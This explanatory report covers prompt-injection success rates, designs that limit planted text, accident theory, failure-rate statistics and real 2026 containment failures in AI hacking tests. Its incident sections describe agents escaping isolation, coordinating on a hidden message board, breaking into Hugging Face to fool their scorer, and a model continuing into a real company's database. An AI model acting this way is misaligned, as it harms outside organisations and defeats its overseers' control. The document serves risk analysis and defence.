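The researchers then rewarded the attacker for variety and trained the agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. But attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

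### What 1% means after a hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Ten attempts would give about 10%, and 500 would give more than 99%. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts below 1%, the department would have to reduce the attacker's success rate per attempt to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

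A hundred attempts is not many. An attacker could send the outpatient department one email a day for a hundred days, each arriving among 200 ordinary messages, or send one email to each of a hundred hospitals that use the same assistant.

Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The formula predicts too much success, especially for long series of attempts:

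| Attempts allowed | Success rate in the test | Prediction if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

One likely explanation is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half of all systems and no chance against the other half, the average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts will succeed against only 43% of systems. For a hospital with one of the vulnerable systems, the attacker's chance is 87%. The formula also ignores learning. An attacker who can see why one attempt failed may do better on the next, which raises his chance above the prediction. Measuring success over many attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt.

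### Success rates in 2026

Developers publish many of these measurements in system cards, the testing reports that accompany a new model. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and the first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The results of OpenAI's own tests come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The last two rows are Gray Swan's own published results, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

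| Model and date of the figures | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's injection test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
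| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests with text planted in tool results | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's tests with planted text | Presumably 1 | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, late 2026 | The same | 15 | 94.3% |

The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's test, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Someone who expects the remaining risk to approach zero can point to these results.

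The zero is less conclusive than it seems. If an attacker had a 1% chance of success in each scenario, the agent would still withstand all 129 about 27% of the time. An earlier zero also failed to predict later results. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a later card reported by VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% for single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later test may simply have used a better attacker.

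Comparisons between companies are even less certain. OpenAI calculated its percentages from individual attacks in its own test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they do not give the probability of a breach in real use. In a browser test from late 2025, Anthropic allowed its attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

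Independent testers avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million contest attempts, or 2.8%, although these figures combine planted instructions with users' own attempts to get forbidden answers. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which did nearly as well as Argon on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result illustrates that a model can do well on one set of attacks and fail on another.

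The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% matters for hospitals. Nemotron is an open model, so a hospital can run it on its own computers and patient data never leave the building. Hospitals have good reasons to want that, but choosing such a model could make injection attacks far more likely to succeed.

### Designs that limit what planted text can do

A success rate of 2% describes the model, but the system around it can still rule out a particular harm. Starting from this idea, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to prevent any outside text an agent reads from triggering a damaging action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful work more restricted agents can do.

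CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was one of the first major designs of this kind. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss.

1. The main model reads the user's request. It has not seen the calendar or any other outside text.
2. It writes a short program with three steps: read today's calendar, have a model format the entries, and email the result to the boss's address.
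3. Conventional software runs the program and fetches the calendar entries, some of which strangers may have written.
4. A second model, which has no tools, formats the entries. Whatever the entries tell it to do, it can only produce text.
5. The software emails that text to the address in the program.

An instruction planted in the calendar cannot add a step, open another file or choose a different recipient, because the program was complete before either model read the calendar. Much like a parameterised query, the program sets the structure of the task first, and the outside text only supplies a value.

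The planted text can still change what goes into the slot. The boss may receive a false schedule, or an insulting message in the user's name. The design also offers no protection if the user's own request contains a planted instruction, for example one he copied from a web page.

CaMeL's design is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, under the name "code-then-execute". Each gives up something different:

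| Pattern | What outside text cannot do | What it can still do | What the assistant gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger anything that is not on the list | Influence which listed action the model picks, if the request itself contains planted text | Any task that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside text | Add or replace a step | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email | Changing the plan in the light of what it reads |
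| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Affect how the system reads other documents | Produce a wrong answer about its own document | Free-text findings, and comparisons between documents |
| Dual model: one model has tools and never sees outside text, and the other reads it but has no tools | Give orders to the model with tools | Put a false value, such as a wrong address, into a slot | Decisions by the main model that depend on the content |
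| Code, then execute: the model writes a program before it reads outside text | Change the program | Change the data that the program handles | Steps that nobody could foresee at the start |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through the user's own words | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Replies that take up details of the question |

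For a department that mostly moves appointments, an action selector may be enough. The assistant could offer another time, confirm a cancellation or pass the message to a clerk, and nothing a stranger wrote could make it do anything else. To sort referral letters, the department could use map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each letter and returns only "urgent" or "routine". An instruction planted in a letter could still get that letter marked urgent, so a patient might jump the queue, but it could not relabel anyone else's letter as routine.

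These patterns help much less with questions about chemotherapy. A useful answer depends on the details of the letter and the record, so some text from outside has to influence what the patient reads. The department can guarantee that the assistant sends the answer only to the patient's address on file, but not that the answer is correct.

In another method, information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, then checks the labels before every action. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft built a system called FIDES that uses this method to apply fixed rules that prevent prompt injection through outside content. Such a system could refuse to send a medical record to an address that came from a stranger's email, even if the program contained that step, but it could not catch a false clinic time in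 a message to the right patient.

Restricting the assistant makes it less useful, and so does filtering. Help Net Security reports that a detector called PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, along with the information the agent needs from it. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the retrained agent did, but the agent it protected completed only about 16% of the users' tasks. Ball and colleagues also proved that a filter with less computing power than the model can miss harmful text.

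The NCSC and OpenAI are therefore probably right about models that read untrusted text and can do almost anything a user can. A hospital that needs its assistant to take only a few actions can rule out particular harms today, if the code enforcing the limits is correct and stays in place. Keeping the limits in place may be harder than getting the code right. The department may start with three standard actions and have twelve after two years, each added by a different manager for a good reason, and one of those actions may let the assistant forward an attachment to an address it found in an email.

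## Looking at the organisation: why accidents recur in complex systems

The assistant in that outpatient department can become dangerous even if none of the managers is careless. Each new action may be harmless by itself, and the leak comes from a combination that nobody reviewed. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, built a theory of accidents around such combinations in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called some accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of certain systems makes them inevitable, even if they are rare and staff try hard to prevent them.

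### Complexity and coupling

In Perrow's terms, a system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack, so that steps follow quickly in a fixed order and nobody can pause the process or substitute for a missing part. Complexity lets small failures combine into a problem the operators don't recognise, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what it is.

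Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a lecturer falls ill, the university can cancel a class and everything else carries on. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

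The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left two valves shut after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the valve had received the command to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Perrow objected to blaming the operators, who could make sense of the readings only afterwards.

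A safeguard is also an extra part, which can break, mislead someone or interfere with something else. The relief valve and the light were both there for safety. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow also thought that no organisation could run such a system well. Complexity requires staff on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires them to follow central rules strictly, and he didn't see how they could do both. A vendor who cites Perrow to excuse a failure leaves out his conclusion that some systems should be abandoned. He wanted to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he judged that their worst accidents outweighed their benefits.

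### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organisations that should have had many accidents by Perrow's reasoning but had very few, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Roberts and Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, later studied how carrier crews coordinate their work.

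These researchers credit several habits. Staff treat a small error as a sign that a larger one may follow, and they distrust simple explanations. They train constantly and check one another's work. On an aircraft carrier, orders normally come from the top, but when the deck gets busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. If that is right, an organisation can combine central rules with local judgement after all.

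Crews also reward people who report their own mistakes. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

Airlines provide the best evidence for this view. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft did not become simpler over those decades, but their engines and navigation improved, which explains part of the fall. Investigators who publish the causes of crashes and pilots who report near-misses without fear of punishment also contributed. The mechanism Perrow described still causes accidents, though. Boeing added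 software to the 737 MAX to stop the nose from rising too far. In two crashes that killed 346 people, faulty readings from a single sensor caused this software to push the nose down when it was not too high.

It is less clear how far the habits transfer to AI developers. The Berkeley group chose organisations because they had succeeded, so we can't learn from its studies how many others had the same habits and failed. Those organisations also knew their technology very well, and it changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

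### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using archives on the US nuclear arsenal. He considered the arsenal a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war and the armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful.

He found many more near-misses than the record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

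A second case involved a safeguard, a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If contact with the radar failed, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If one had detonated and destroyed the radar, it might have looked to commanders exactly like a Soviet attack.

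Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accident theory more strongly. He added that organisations often fail to learn because their members have interests to protect. Officers played down incidents or blamed individuals, and secrecy kept the lessons from others who needed them. In a 2004 article, he listed three ways adding guards can backfire: one fault may disable them all, each may relax because the others are watching, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

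A defender of the high-reliability view can reply that the last safeguards worked, since no bomb detonated and the fighters stayed on the ground. A near-miss is evidence for both sides, and nobody can say how much of the outcome was luck. Sagan's findings on concealment are harder to answer, because an organisation cannot learn from near-misses that its members hide.

### Which uses of AI are complex and tightly coupled

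Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, argued that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents. They often run in opaque, tightly coupled networks and under competitive pressure, so a failure can spread before anyone notices it. He considered large cascading errors inevitable, but used Perrow's theory to derive advice on safer deployment. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) expected coupling to tighten as AI systems increasingly interact with one another directly, and thought a normal accident would eventually happen. Dietterich (2018) drew on the rival theory, arguing that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

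Perrow's test applies to whole systems, so "AI" is too broad a category for it. A language model's inner workings are opaque wherever it runs, but how tightly it is coupled depends on what an organisation connects it to. A model that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to edit is loosely coupled, because the letter can wait. Software that controls one morphine pump from a few measurements is tightly coupled, because an overdose can stop a patient's breathing within minutes, but it can be simple enough for nurses to understand. Agents that search the medical literature for a research group may interact in unexpected ways, but the researchers can switch them off and start again next week.

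Both properties are present when many agents share files, passwords and tools and act without waiting for a person. They are also present in a hospital that lets AI systems prioritise referrals, order tests and assign beds, each using the output of the one before. Managers can also move a system into this category without noticing. The clerk who sends the assistant's drafts checks them and provides slack, so a department that removes her to save three hours a day tightens the coupling.

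### The Hugging Face breach

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, so that they know what protections it needs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the breach in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour.

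*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They tried to fool the program that scored their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. According to OpenAI, the scoring program did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

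This incident resembles the accidents Perrow described. OpenAI had provided an internal service that supplied software packages, partly so that test machines would not have to contact public sources directly. Although the service was meant to limit outside contact, it became the agents' main route to the internet, and because every agent could use it, they also communicated through it. OpenAI describes the breach as the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

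But OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the damaged service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

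OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be slightly too favourable, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitoring. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its remedies are adequate, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

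### One contractor, four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that six of these runs had led to break-ins at three outside organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security-testing company that supplied the test environments.

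In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued even after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. A newer research model stopped in a similar situation. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. The company found it while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. All four incidents involved the same contractor and a misconfiguration that left the machines online.

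Three other developers had the same problem. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the environments in an incident at Meta and in an OpenAI case separate from the Hugging Face breach. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the fictional target in one of these cases had the same name as a real company.

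Irregular told Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and later said the same of Google's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching company name in one scenario to human oversight, but two of Anthropic's first three incidents did not depend on the name, so it can't be the whole explanation. The open internet connection is the better candidate for the shared cause, because a matching name would have done no harm without it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Because such failures happen, multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can badly understate a risk.

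The Hugging Face breach does not share that cause. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly warns against treating the two as one story. The organisations nevertheless made some similar mistakes:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's internal tests | Anthropic's tests with Irregular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation from the internet | Present, but agents got through it | Missing |
| Checks before the tests | OpenAI had tested the isolation | Neither company checked every connection thoroughly |
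| Monitoring during the tests | Reasoning monitors did not cover these tests | Too little to reveal the problem |
| Response to early signs | Staff saw signs from May but let tests continue or restart | Nobody noticed from January to July |
| Protections of released products | Mostly off | Off |

Both companies turned off the usual protections to measure what the models could do without them. That is reasonable for a test, but safety then depends almost entirely on the isolation. At Irregular, two organisations could have checked the isolation, and neither did so properly. Sagan's point about guards who relax because others are also on watch may apply, although neither company has published enough to show that it does.

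### Inevitable, or badly configured?

The case for inevitability rests mainly on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the agents still got through by combining previously unknown weaknesses. The company repaired what it found, and within a day of the restart the agents had another way out. Similar failures have happened elsewhere. Anthropic mentions a further incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. As models get better at finding weaknesses, a barrier that was adequate last year may no longer be enough.

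Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the breach was an avoidable failure of security operations. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared component with network access, although engineers have known for more than 30 years to expect isolation to fail and to limit the damage when it does. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the recent testing failures.

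The second reading is clearly right for the contractor cases. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure when he spoke to an audience in November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. Someone could have found the fault before the tests began by trying to reach an outside website from a test machine. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where several failures interact unexpectedly even though everyone tries hard to be safe, which excludes a single missing barrier that nobody checked.

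The Hugging Face breach comes closer to fitting Perrow's theory, because the way the agents combined was hard to foresee. But it lacked the tight coupling the theory requires. A reactor goes on producing heat after its operators shut it down, whereas OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point and lost only time and some results. It had more than six weeks between the first signs and the attack, and events moved fast only at the end, when hundreds of agents joined within hours. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule resembles the practice of carrier crews, and it might have been enough to stop the breach had it been in place in June.

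Still, accidents can keep happening even when each one is avoidable. Sagan's explanation was that organisations know the right habits but drop them when they are in a hurry or have something to hide, and the incidents of 2026 offer some support for this. Google did not announce its incident until a newspaper reported it. The company's reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped itself. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents. If an airline kept a near-miss to itself because the pilot had recovered in time, other airlines could not learn from it.

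AI organisations can report near-misses and learn from them. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no agents hacking outsiders. It also disclosed two attacks on its systems by human intruders. The consequences were limited, but METR treated the attacks as near-misses and spent more on security. It has called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst AI incidents, as they do after plane crashes.

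Systems in hospitals and air defence can be much more tightly coupled than OpenAI's tests were, so the organisations that run them have more reason to preserve slack before they need it. A developer that stops a test loses some time, but a hospital that stops a system which orders medical tests and assigns beds may have nobody left on the night shift who knows how to do that work by hand. An air-defence crew may have only minutes before a missile arrives.

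## Estimating the risk that remains

A hospital that has to decide how much slack to keep, or whether to use an AI system at all, needs a rough idea of how often the system will fail and how much harm the failures will do. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fix what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions.
2. List the hazards.
3. Trace how each hazard could lead to harm.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
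5. Subtract the effect of the safeguards.
6. State how uncertain the result is.

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 200,000 messages a year and wants an assistant built on a language model to label each one urgent or routine. An error rate means little until the hospitals have described which messages the assistant will handle, such as those in Polish or from parents of small children, because it may do worse on some kinds than on others. Ziosi and colleagues add that the description should cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, which most organisations do not list systematically. For example, clerks may stop reading messages labelled routine, and patients may learn that the words "chest pain" get a faster reply. Most standards for AI risk were written for systems with a narrow task, so they fit general-purpose models badly. The hospitals can avoid part of that difficulty by using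 the model only to label messages.

### Two ways to look for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. The mail server, for example, could go down or deliver a message twice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes an extended version that also ranks failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Engineers often rate each of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. An urgent message labelled routine might score 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. A wrong clinic time might also score 144 (3 × 6 × 8), although few people would consider the two errors equally serious.

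Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best on parts whose failures analysts can list. A language model is a single part with one very broad failure mode, a wrong output, which analysts cannot break down further. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it tends to miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better at finding those accidents. Analysts draw a diagram showing what each person or machine controls and what information comes back to them. They then ask whether each instruction could be dangerous if it is given, left out, or given too early or too late. The assistant's label controls which messages the clerks open first. Suppose the clerks open routine messages only after two days, and nobody tells the supplier when a label was wrong. An urgent message labelled routine then waits two days, and the same mistake can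 happen again, although nothing has broken. Touzet and colleagues consider STPA well suited to complex systems of people and machines.

STPA doesn't give probabilities, though. Analysts can use it to identify a wrong label as dangerous, but not to predict which messages will be mislabeled, because nobody can read the model's rules for assigning labels. The diagram also includes only the connections the analysts know about, so a diagram of OpenAI's hacking tests would probably have left out the route the agents used to exchange messages.

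After listing the hazards, analysts can write out each path to harm as a chain of events. In this case, the assistant labels an urgent message as routine, each safeguard fails to catch the mistake, the patient doesn't phone, and the delay makes his illness worse. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives the probability of harm by that path, as long as each probability is estimated given that the earlier events have happened.

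### What 3,000 clean tests show

The hospitals can estimate the first probability by testing. Suppose they run the assistant on 3,000 past messages, chosen at random, and find no urgent message labelled routine. If the true failure rate per message is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

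With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 200 failures a year in 200,000 messages. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the same approach works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, or about 300 failures a year.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in their trials. That limit can be far above the true rate. The assistant may fail only once in 100,000 messages, but the hospitals can't establish that from 3,000 tests without a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the people who check the assistant's labels overlook half of its mistakes, the upper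 limit doubles to 400 failures a year. And if the 3,000 messages are 300 messages in ten wordings each, the tests are not independent and provide much weaker evidence.

The hospitals could learn more from the same effort by testing the assistant only on urgent messages. If 2% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 in which this failure can occur. If the assistant instead labels 3,000 urgent messages and gets them all right, the upper limit on its miss rate among urgent messages is 0.1%. The hospitals receive 4,000 urgent messages a year, so the upper limit on failures falls from 200 a year to four. This method works only for failures that someone has anticipated.

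Very low failure rates are impractical to verify by testing. To show that the assistant fails less than once in a million messages, the hospitals would need about three million tests without a failure. At one minute per label, checking them would take one nurse 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. A single failure among the three million would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million.

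Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, observing a single failure would take over a million years with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000. They found one case where testing could be much faster. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But they add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is also a problem for the hospitals.

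Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. If he knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, his probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, he can therefore give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. To believe that it will probably last a million hours, he must essentially have believed that before the test. A supplier's good record provides only limited assurance. If all eight of its earlier products met the requirement, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it, and only if the ninth is similar to the others.

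Other writers have since cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they set one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have made much longer test runs practical. The remaining doubt is then mostly about whether the test program correctly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. That doubt is small for a maximum dose, which a program can check exactly, and large for a letter to a patient.

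### Safeguards that miss the same cases

The hospitals can add safeguards to catch the assistant's mistakes. Suppose they add a program that searches routine messages for alarming phrases and misses 10% of the urgent ones, and a clerk who skims the routine messages every afternoon and misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the urgent messages. If the assistant labels 200 urgent messages as routine each year, both safeguards miss an average of one.

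But a message without any alarming phrase is hard for the clerk too. Suppose she always misses 20% of the cases that the program misses, and 5% of the rest. Together they then miss

0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 2.4%,

which is almost five times as much. Testing the clerk separately would hardly reveal this. If she also misses 5% of the cases the program catches, she misses 6.9% of all cases, which doesn't look very different from 5%. If the hospitals know only that the two safeguards miss 10% and 5%, the share that both miss could be anything from 0 to 5%.

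The table starts from the ceiling of 200 wrong labels a year and assumes that one delay in ten does serious harm:

| How the misses overlap | Both safeguards miss | Urgent messages that wait | Serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They are independent | 0.5% | 1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The clerk always misses 20% of what the program misses | 2.4% | 4.8 a year | About once in 2 years |
| The program misses everything that the clerk misses | 5% | 10 a year | Once a year |

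In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that the programmers made similar errors. Another, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

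Such an overlap is also easy to miss in testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Someone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

There are many reasons to expect the safeguards on an AI system to miss some of the same errors. Two language models that check each other have probably learned from much of the same text. A clerk with automation bias is most likely to miss an error when the assistant's answer sounds confident. The common cause can also be outside the system, as when one contractor's misconfiguration left several AI developers' tests connected to the internet. The practical remedy is to test the second safeguard on cases the first has missed, instead of testing both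 on the same random sample and multiplying their miss rates.

### When the next case differs from the test

All of this assumes that future messages resemble the test messages. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict one rate from the other. If the hospitals tested the assistant on messages from adults and then open a children's clinic, their 3,000 clean tests provide little evidence of how it will handle the new messages.

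An update to the model also weakens the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit on how serious the new one is. Developers of a conventional program at least know which lines they changed, but retraining can change weights throughout a model, so the hospitals would have to repeat their tests after every update. At one minute per label, 3,000 tests take 50 hours, so the hospitals would spend 300 hours a year labeling if the supplier updated its model every two months.

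Attackers are harder to account for, because the 3/n rule assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tests. Ordinary patients may never write the one unusual sentence that reliably makes the assistant label a message as routine, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The hospitals therefore need a separate estimate for attacks, based on tests by people who are trying to make the assistant fail.

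### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a flight computer, a language model might behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

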